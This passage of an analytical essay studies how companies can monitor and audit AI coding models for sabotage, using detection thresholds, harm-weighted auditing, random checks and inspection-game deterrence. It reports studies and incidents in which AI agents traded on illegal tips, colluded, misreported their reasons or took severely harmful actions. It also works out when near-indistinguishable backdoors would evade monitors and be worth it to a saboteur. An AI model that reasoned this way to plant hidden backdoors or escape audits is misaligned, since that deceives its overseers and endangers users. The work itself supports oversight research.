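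Reading whole skill files instead of selected passages had no such effect. It caught 80.4% of the malicious files with 1.76% false alarms, which implies a separation of 3.0, the same as before. The extra text seems to have made the model more willing to object without making it better at telling the files apart. Lowering the model's threshold for the selected passages caught 82.4% with 1.33% false alarms, which is better on both counts and much cheaper. (Yang and colleagues found that threshold after seeing the test results, so it may flatter the cheaper method a little.)

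Extra evidence can make detection worse if the monitor gives it too much weight. *Cost-Aware Hierarchical Multi-Agent Ransomware Detection and Family Attribution* (Iqbal, Asif and colleagues, 2026) combined three kinds of evidence about suspicious programs: their code, their behaviour when run, and the contents of the computer's memory. The memory evidence was nearly useless for detection on its own, and adding it to the other two lowered the catch rate from 93% to 88%, with almost no change in false alarms. The paper's adaptive system used all three only on the 6% of programs it classed as hard enough to need them, and it was right on only 44% of those.

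Iqbal and colleagues also had a small language model review doubtful cases. It caught 330 more ransomware programs but raised 320 more false alarms and more than doubled the cost of analysis. That may be tolerable when half the programs are ransomware, as in this test, but at the running example's base rate it would mean about 970 more false alarms for each extra backdoor caught. Even in the test, the review was probably a poor use of computing. The original scores had an area under the ROC curve of 0.9989, which implies a detection rate of at least 97.9% at the reviewer's false alarm rate of 5.2%. The reviewer detected 93.6%, so lowering the threshold on the original scores would have caught more ransomware at the same false alarm rate.

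More computing does help a monitor that scores inconsistently. In the earlier example, random error as large as the natural spread of honest scores cut the separation from 2 to 1.4. The company can undo much of that by averaging several independent readings of each submission:

| Readings averaged | Separation | Caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 18% |
| 4 | 1.79 | 30% |
| 16 | 1.94 | 35% |
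| No limit | 2.00 | 37% |

Most of the gain comes from the first few readings. If the monitor makes the same mistake every time, averaging won't remove it.

For near-indistinguishable attacks, money is usually better spent on finding the right missing file than on rereading the same one. Suppose five of the ten backdoors resemble the time-zone mismatch, and showing the monitor the related code makes them as easy to catch as sneaky attacks, while the other five stay near-indistinguishable. The average catch rate at a 1% false alarm rate then rises from 3% to 20%.

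### Auditing by possible harm

A company with a fixed number of audits can rank submissions by the probability of sabotage multiplied by the harm it would do, rather than by suspicion alone. Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues (2022), in *A new perspective on classification*, prove that ranking tasks by expected payoff is the best way to use limited staff, even when the company doesn't know in advance how many tasks its staff will complete.

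The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) faces much the same choice. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) used IRS records to estimate how much different rankings would recover from about 1.1 million audits a year. Ranking taxpayers by how likely they were to have underreported their tax would recover $3 billion to $6 billion, depending on the model. Ranking them by the expected amount would recover $10.2 billion. Under the second method, 20% to 23% of audits were of people who owed nothing extra, compared with 4% to 13% under the first, so choosing by precision alone would have favored the method that recovered less.

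Suppose a tenth of the submissions in the running example touch passwords or payments, and a backdoor in that sensitive code does 20 times as much harm as one elsewhere. Suppose also that backdoors are equally common in both kinds of code, so one of the ten backdoors is in sensitive code. If a backdoor elsewhere does one unit of harm, all ten could do 29 units. The table shows how much of that harm roughly 100 audits a week would prevent.

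| How the company chooses audits | Harm prevented, sneaky attacks | Harm prevented, near-indistinguishable attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicion alone | 10.8 | 1.0 |
| Suspicion and possible harm | 16.3 | 4.3 |
| Random checks of sensitive code | 2.0 | 2.0 |

For sneaky attacks, considering harm when choosing what to audit prevents about 50% more harm, although the auditors find 2.4 backdoors a week instead of 3.7. For near-indistinguishable attacks, the suspicion scores contain so little information that the company should audit only sensitive code. Even random checks of that code prevent twice as much harm as following the suspicion scores across all the code.

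The ranking needs only a rough idea of which code is sensitive, and most companies already have one. But if sensitive code takes longer to read, the company should rank by expected harm per hour of reading. The tax audits that recovered the most money cost more than twice as much as the others, so part of their advantage came from a larger budget.

### Random checks

Random checks are a poor way to find sabotage. Auditing a random 1% of submissions catches 1% of the backdoors, whereas auditing the 1% with the highest suspicion scores catches about 3% of near-indistinguishable attacks and 37% of sneaky ones.

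Random checks are more likely to find at least one attack when there are many. With n attacks, a random 1% check includes at least one with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 10% for ten attacks and 63% for 100. At ten backdoors a week, reaching 100 takes ten weeks. A single discovery could be enough to make the company stop using the model and search its earlier work. But auditors may not recognise every backdoor they open. If they recognise only half, the chance of finding at least one falls to 5% for ten attacks and 39% for 100.

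The advantage of random checks is that they catch 1% of every kind of attack. The monitor catches 3% on average, but a model that always used a trick the monitor rates as harmless could reduce that to nearly zero.

A company might therefore spend ten of its 100 weekly audits on random submissions. It would then find about 0.2 fewer sneaky backdoors a week among the highest-scoring submissions. The random audits would find a backdoor only about once every two years, so their main use would be to put an upper bound on how common undetected sabotage could be. After a year of 520 random audits with no backdoors, the company could be 95% confident that the base rate was below about 0.6%, which still allows nearly 60 backdoors a week. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 audits with no backdoors, or 1,000 hours of reading. Random checks can thus rule out widespread sabotage with fairly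 little auditing, but not the rare sabotage in the running example.

Sometimes the best policy lies between random and targeted checks. *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* (Press, 2009) considers airport screening in which officers may repeatedly pick the same innocent traveller. *More Research on the Effectiveness of Terrorist Profiling* (Schneier, 2010) quotes the result that screening people in proportion to how suspicious they seem works no better than choosing them at random.

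The same reasoning applies to a company that spot-checks one of N long-running agents at a time. Suppose exactly one is a saboteur. If agent i is the saboteur with probability pᵢ, and the company picks it for each check with probability sᵢ, the expected number of checks needed to find the saboteur is the sum of pᵢ/sᵢ. That sum is N whether the company checks all agents equally often (sᵢ = 1/N) or in proportion to how suspicious they are (sᵢ = pᵢ). It is smallest when sᵢ is proportional to the square root of pᵢ. If ten of 100 agents are each nine times as suspicious as each of the rest, the company should check them three times as often, which lowers the expected number of checks from 100 to 80. This reasoning doesn't apply to the ordinary audit queue, where staff read each submission only once.

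The tax authority also audits a random sample of taxpayers, about 72,000 over five years in the data Black and colleagues used. Those audits showed that the rate of underreporting rises with income, although regular audits had often focused on people with low incomes. But Black and colleagues cite earlier work finding that even random audits understate evasion by people with high incomes. Choosing cases at random removes the bias in which ones auditors open, but it doesn't help them recognise a well-hidden problem.

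## Would a model choose the subtle attack?

Nobody can yet say with confidence whether a model would choose the subtle attack. A developer can measure how well a model sabotages its work subtly by asking it to try. But the developer has to infer from the model's behaviour whether it would do so unasked, and successful subtle sabotage leaves little evidence. The models in Anthropic's 2026 incidents did not hide what they were doing, but that is weak evidence about how a model with a reason to hide would behave.

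### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A model's ability to do something when it tries is different from its disposition, which is what it tends to do without being asked. For example, an accountant may know how to hide a theft but never steal.

In February 2026, Anthropic reported no sign that Claude Opus 4.6 consistently pursued dangerous goals. It also found the model significantly better than its predecessors at completing a suspicious side task unnoticed when told to, with a success rate of 18%. Even ability is hard to measure. Anthropic also checked whether the model could misbehave so rarely that testing would miss it, but did not rely on the result because the model was clearly performing below its ability.

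A model's tendency to choose subtle attacks determines how much sabotage a threshold catches, but it hardly affects how much review the threshold requires. The table uses the running example's ten backdoors a week and the two thresholds that catch nine of them.

| Threshold set for | Audit hours a week | Caught if attacks are blatant | Caught if attacks are sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant attacks | 14 | 9.0 | 2.4 |
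| Sneaky attacks | 790 | 10.0 | 9.0 |

The lower threshold requires 776 extra hours a week however the model attacks, because nearly all the extra flags are on honest work. It catches one more backdoor a week if the model only attacks blatantly, and 6.6 more if it attacks subtly.

Suppose the company thinks a sabotaging model has a 10% chance of being sneaky and a 90% chance of being blatant. The lower threshold then requires about 500 hours of auditing per extra backdoor caught. If the model has only a 1% chance of sabotaging its work, the expected time rises to about 50,000 hours, or 25 years of one auditor's time. That could still be worth spending to prevent a catastrophe, but not to prevent an ordinary security flaw.

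### The inspection game

The two-curve model treats the subtlety of attacks as given, but a saboteur with a goal would choose it, taking the company's checks into account. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) makes the same distinction between quality control, where no adversary acts strategically, and inspection, where somebody may be breaking a rule on purpose. Ordinary code review is mostly quality control in this sense.

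The theory of inspection games grew out of arms control in the 1960s. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) presents it as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing, which Neyman and Pearson studied.

Dresher described the classic version in a 1962 memorandum for the RAND Corporation. An inspector has a fixed number of inspections to spread over a larger number of periods. The other side plans one violation and can count the inspector's visits. If the violation falls in a period with an inspection, the inspector catches it and the game ends.

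*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives a general solution. If there are three days and one inspection, and a violator gains 1 by succeeding and loses 1 by failing, the inspector should visit on the first, second and third days with probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The last day gets the most weight because a violator who has seen the only inspection pass is free to act. An AI company would have the same problem if its model could tell that no audits were left that week.

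In Dresher's game, both sides act at random, and the violator sometimes breaks the rule. Maschler showed in 1966 that the inspector does better by announcing a random schedule and committing to it. At the right inspection rate, the other side gains nothing from a violation and complies for as long as any inspections remain. The commitment has to be credible, since an inspector who expects compliance would rather save the inspection. An audit team that has found nothing for a year faces the same temptation to cut its audits, but those audits may be why it found nothing.

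### The audit rate that deters

Suppose a saboteur gains G from a backdoor that nobody discovers and loses L if an auditor recognises it. The company audits a share a of submissions at random, and auditors recognise a share r of the backdoors they open. The chance of discovery is a × r, so the saboteur's average payoff is

G × (1 − ar) − L × ar.

Honest work pays 0. Sabotage is therefore a losing bet when

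a > G / (r × (G + L)).

Avenhaus and Krieger's payoffs for detected and undetected violations lead to the same condition. If an undetected violation gains 1 and a detected one loses 9, the company has to audit 11% of submissions to deter violations when auditors recognise 90% of backdoors, and 25% when they recognise 40%. When they recognise only 5%, the required audit rate is 200%, which is impossible. With these payoffs, even auditing every submission deters violations only if auditors recognise more than 10% of backdoors.

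False accusations make deterrence harder because they lower the payoff from honesty. If auditors wrongly flag 10% of the honest work they review, and each false accusation lowers the model's payoff by 1, the audit rate needed for deterrence rises from 25% to about 26%.

The company in the running example can audit only 1% of its submissions. If it chose them at random and auditors recognised 90% of the backdoors they saw, auditing would deter a saboteur only if the loss from being caught were more than 110 times the gain from succeeding. A monitor raises the chance that an auditor opens a harmful submission, but more for some attacks than for others. The next table uses assumed recognition rates of 90% for blatant backdoors, 40% for sneaky ones and 5% for near-indistinguishable ones.

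| Attack | Reaches an auditor | Chance of discovery | Saboteur's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant | 95% | 86% | −7.6 |
| Sneaky | 37% | 15% | −0.5 |
| Near-indistinguishable | 3% | 0.2% | +1.0 |

A calculating saboteur would give up blatant and sneaky attacks and use only the third kind. But 50 audits a week are only just enough to deter sneaky attacks, with about an 11% chance of discovery. If audits fall to 20 a week, the chance drops to 7% and sneaky attacks become worthwhile.

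The saboteur also has to believe that audits will happen. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025) models a firm that doesn't know whether its inspector has the capacity to audit. Each missed audit makes the firm more confident that capacity is short, and eventually it expects few audits even if the inspector is trying as hard as possible. A guaranteed minimum audit rate limits what the firm can gain from this. An AI model might learn of a shortage more directly if published figures, such as Anthropic's 20 transcripts a week, ended up in its training data.

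All these results depend on the ratio of loss to gain, and Avenhaus and Krieger warn that in many applications people can estimate such values only very roughly, if at all. They recall a dispute at the International Atomic Energy Agency, where administrators wanted to replace judgments about states' differing incentives with a single detection probability. The statistician Carl Bennett said the administrators were looking for "a technical solution of a political problem". Choosing a gain of 1 and a loss of 9 for an AI model has the same weakness.

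### Does an AI model have anything to lose?

A company that discovers sabotage can retrain the model, withdraw it or search its earlier work. Retraining may improve the model's later behaviour whether or not the model has a preference about being retrained. But the prospect of retraining deters a model only if it has goals beyond its current task and predicts that discovery would interfere with them.

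Experiments suggest that models respond to the risk of detection, though not reliably. In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) put seven older open-weight models in charge of a simulated investment portfolio and gave them an illegal tip about a merger. Single agents traded on the tip in 45% of runs when the prompt described a low risk of detection, and in 22% when it described a high risk. For teams of three agents, the rate fell only from 67.5% to 61.5%.

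A calculating trader would switch from always trading to never trading once the risk passed a certain point. The seven models instead halved their trading rate on average, which looks more like a response to wording, although some of them may have switched more sharply. The models that did trade were no more honest under high risk, where single agents misreported their reasons after 89% of trades, compared with 88% under low risk. Instructions made a larger difference. Agents kept up a deception under questioning in 7% of all single-agent runs with an ethical system prompt and in 60% with a ruthless one.

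In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), telling agents that they were being watched generally reduced collusion only marginally. In one case, where the prompt hinted at collusion without asking for it, agents colluded significantly more after being told that their thoughts would be monitored.

*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) told agents that a human auditor reviewed their shared chat. They cheated slightly less, though that comparison was exploratory. They also posted twice as often about their own tasks, mostly to point out a contradictory test. The paper suggests they treated the auditor as an audience rather than a threat. If so, announcing audits might be more useful for encouraging agents to report problems than for frightening them.

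Penalties from other players also seem to affect models differently from people. In one standard game, players contribute to a common pot and can pay to punish each other. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that AI agents' contributions fell by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens when punishment was allowed, whereas people's final contributions rose by about 12 tokens in the human study it used for comparison. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that contributions fell furthest among the models that spent most on punishment. Neither result concerns sabotage, but both are reasons not to assume that models will behave like human offenders.

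A company therefore can't count on the 11% or 25% audit rate to deter an AI model. Those rates apply to a saboteur that weighs long-term gains against losses, which a reckless model doesn't do. Anthropic describes a model that might, one that would decide it couldn't risk discovery and so would either do nothing or do only what could stay unnoticed for many months after its public release. Anthropic considers such a model very unlikely at or below the level of early 2026 models, because it would expect intermediate failures to give some warning first.

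### Does subtlety cost the saboteur anything?

Subtle sabotage would be less worrying if it always did less harm. *Wealth or Stealth?* (2025) describes such a trade-off in a mathematical model of insider trading, where more aggressive trading earns more but raises the chance of prosecution. The insider also becomes harder to identify as the number of ordinary traders grows, much as honest submissions make a backdoor harder to spot.

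There is a real trade-off between subtlety and damage when harm builds up through many small distortions, because making each one smaller also reduces the total harm. Subtle sabotage can also fail more often, since a colleague may fix something like the time-zone mismatch as an ordinary bug.

The trade-off is much weaker when harm depends on what a flaw exposes. The planted flaw that unprompted reviewers found least often wrote users' passwords to an error log, which could expose every user's account. A missing permission check can be just as damaging, and honest programmers regularly forget to include one.

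Repetition also favours subtle attacks. Suppose the company stops using the model the first time an auditor recognises a backdoor, and that discoveries are independent. If each attack has a probability c of being discovered, the saboteur completes (1 − c)/c attacks on average before the first discovery. At the rates in the deterrence table, that is about 0.2 blatant attacks, 5.7 sneaky ones or 590 near-indistinguishable ones. Near-indistinguishable attacks could therefore each do a hundredth of the harm of a sneaky one and still do about as much harm in total. At ten attacks a week, though, the 590 would take more than a year, so a company that replaces its models every few months would reduce that total harm.

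A saboteur that fears discovery has more reason to choose a subtle attack. If it had nothing to lose and were making a single attack, it would choose a near-indistinguishable attack over a sneaky one only if the former kept at least 85% of the sneaky attack's gain. If being caught meant a loss of 9, the sneaky attack would not be worth attempting, but the near-indistinguishable one would be, even with a fiftieth of the gain. If penalties work on a model, they may therefore reduce the amount of sabotage and make what remains harder to find.

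### The worst possible attack or the behaviour so far?

A company could set its thresholds for the subtlest attack the model can make, or for the kind of misbehaviour it has shown.

The case for assuming the worst is that a model's disposition can change with circumstances nobody thought to test. In *A Push Down the Mountain* (2026), an AI trading agent became more willing to help manipulate the silver market when another trader described the losses they were facing. When similar language came from management, the agent increased its own trading instead. Disposition also changes between versions. When Anthropic recreated part of the 2026 incidents as a test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning that the problem was so severe. They had never included a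 cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and had no permitted solution.

Inspection theory also offers some support. Von Stengel proves that, if the penalty for each violation is proportional to its reward, the best inspection schedule depends only on how many periods and inspections remain. The inspector doesn't need to know how many violations the other side intends or how many have already succeeded. A company can plan this way without guessing its model's intentions, but it still has to estimate how well its auditors recognise sabotage.

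There is also a good case for planning around observed behaviour, and only part of it is about cost. Anthropic argues that people had used Claude Opus 4.5 widely enough, including for important work, that consistent hidden goals would probably have produced warning signs. Opus 4.6 was similar in training and ability. Anthropic's researchers have also found it hard to create a subtle saboteur on purpose. In one project, they needed heavy-handed training to give a model a hidden objective, then more training to stop it from readily confessing.

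Anthropic has tested its audits on models it had deliberately made misbehave. An automated audit identified 7 of 10 odd behaviours, and one of the three it missed was a passive form of research sabotage that looks like ordinary incompetence. In a later exercise, a person working with an automated auditor identified all three sabotaging models and cleared both harmless ones, but nobody had trained the sabotaging models to hide. The audits therefore look strongest against open misbehaviour. Anthropic also says its argument from experience can't establish in advance that future models will be safe.

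Assuming the worst everywhere is impractical in any case, since guarding against near-indistinguishable attacks would take 65 full-time auditors. Looking for imagined sabotage also leaves less time to catch the overreach that agents actually engage in.

A company can do better by using the threshold for sneaky attacks only on the tenth of submissions that touch passwords or payments, and the threshold for blatant attacks on the rest. Its staff would then need about 92 hours a week for review instead of 790, and would still receive 90% of the sneaky backdoors in the code where they could do the most harm. For attacks that are nearly indistinguishable from honest code, keeping the model away from that sensitive code would help more than lowering the threshold.

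### Reckless but not hidden

Anthropic concluded that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions in the four incidents. The models kept to their assigned exercises and didn't coordinate with other agents, and some tried to stop the task. The attacks were long, so models strongly inclined to hide their actions would have had plenty of opportunity.

But these models had little reason to hide. Their instructions told them to break into a target, so they could treat the attack as their assigned task. A model that writes a backdoor into its employer's code without being asked has more reason to hide it, so a developer can infer little about that case from the openness seen here. Mythos 5 also showed a small sign of adjusting what it disclosed. In later questioning, it more readily admitted possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

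Other experiments show that models that break rules don't always hide it. In *Sticky Collusion* (2026), pairs of GPT-6-Luna agents had learned to approve each other's work without the required evidence. They did so in 50 of 60 verdicts, compared with 5 of 60 for new agents, and then truthfully told an auditor that the evidence had never arrived. By contrast, the older models in Onyame and colleagues' trading simulation misreported their reasons after about nine in ten illegal trades. Concealment evidently varies widely with the model and the situation, so four incidents from one kind of exercise aren't enough to establish how Claude would behave elsewhere.

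Finding no subtle sabotage is weak evidence that none occurred, because the checks would probably have missed it. Suppose the company in the running example goes a year without discovering a backdoor. If the model had been making ten sneaky attacks a week, the chance of going one month without a discovery would be about 1 in 600, so the company can practically rule that out. If it had been making ten near-indistinguishable attacks a week, the chance of going the full year without a discovery would still be 41%. A company that started out thinking there was a 10% chance of near-indistinguishable attacks at that rate should lower its estimate only to about 4%. If the suspected rate was one attack a week, it should lower its estimate only to 9%.

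Very rare sabotage is hard to rule out even when it is easier to spot. A model that made a single sneaky attack in the year would have an 85% chance of not being caught.
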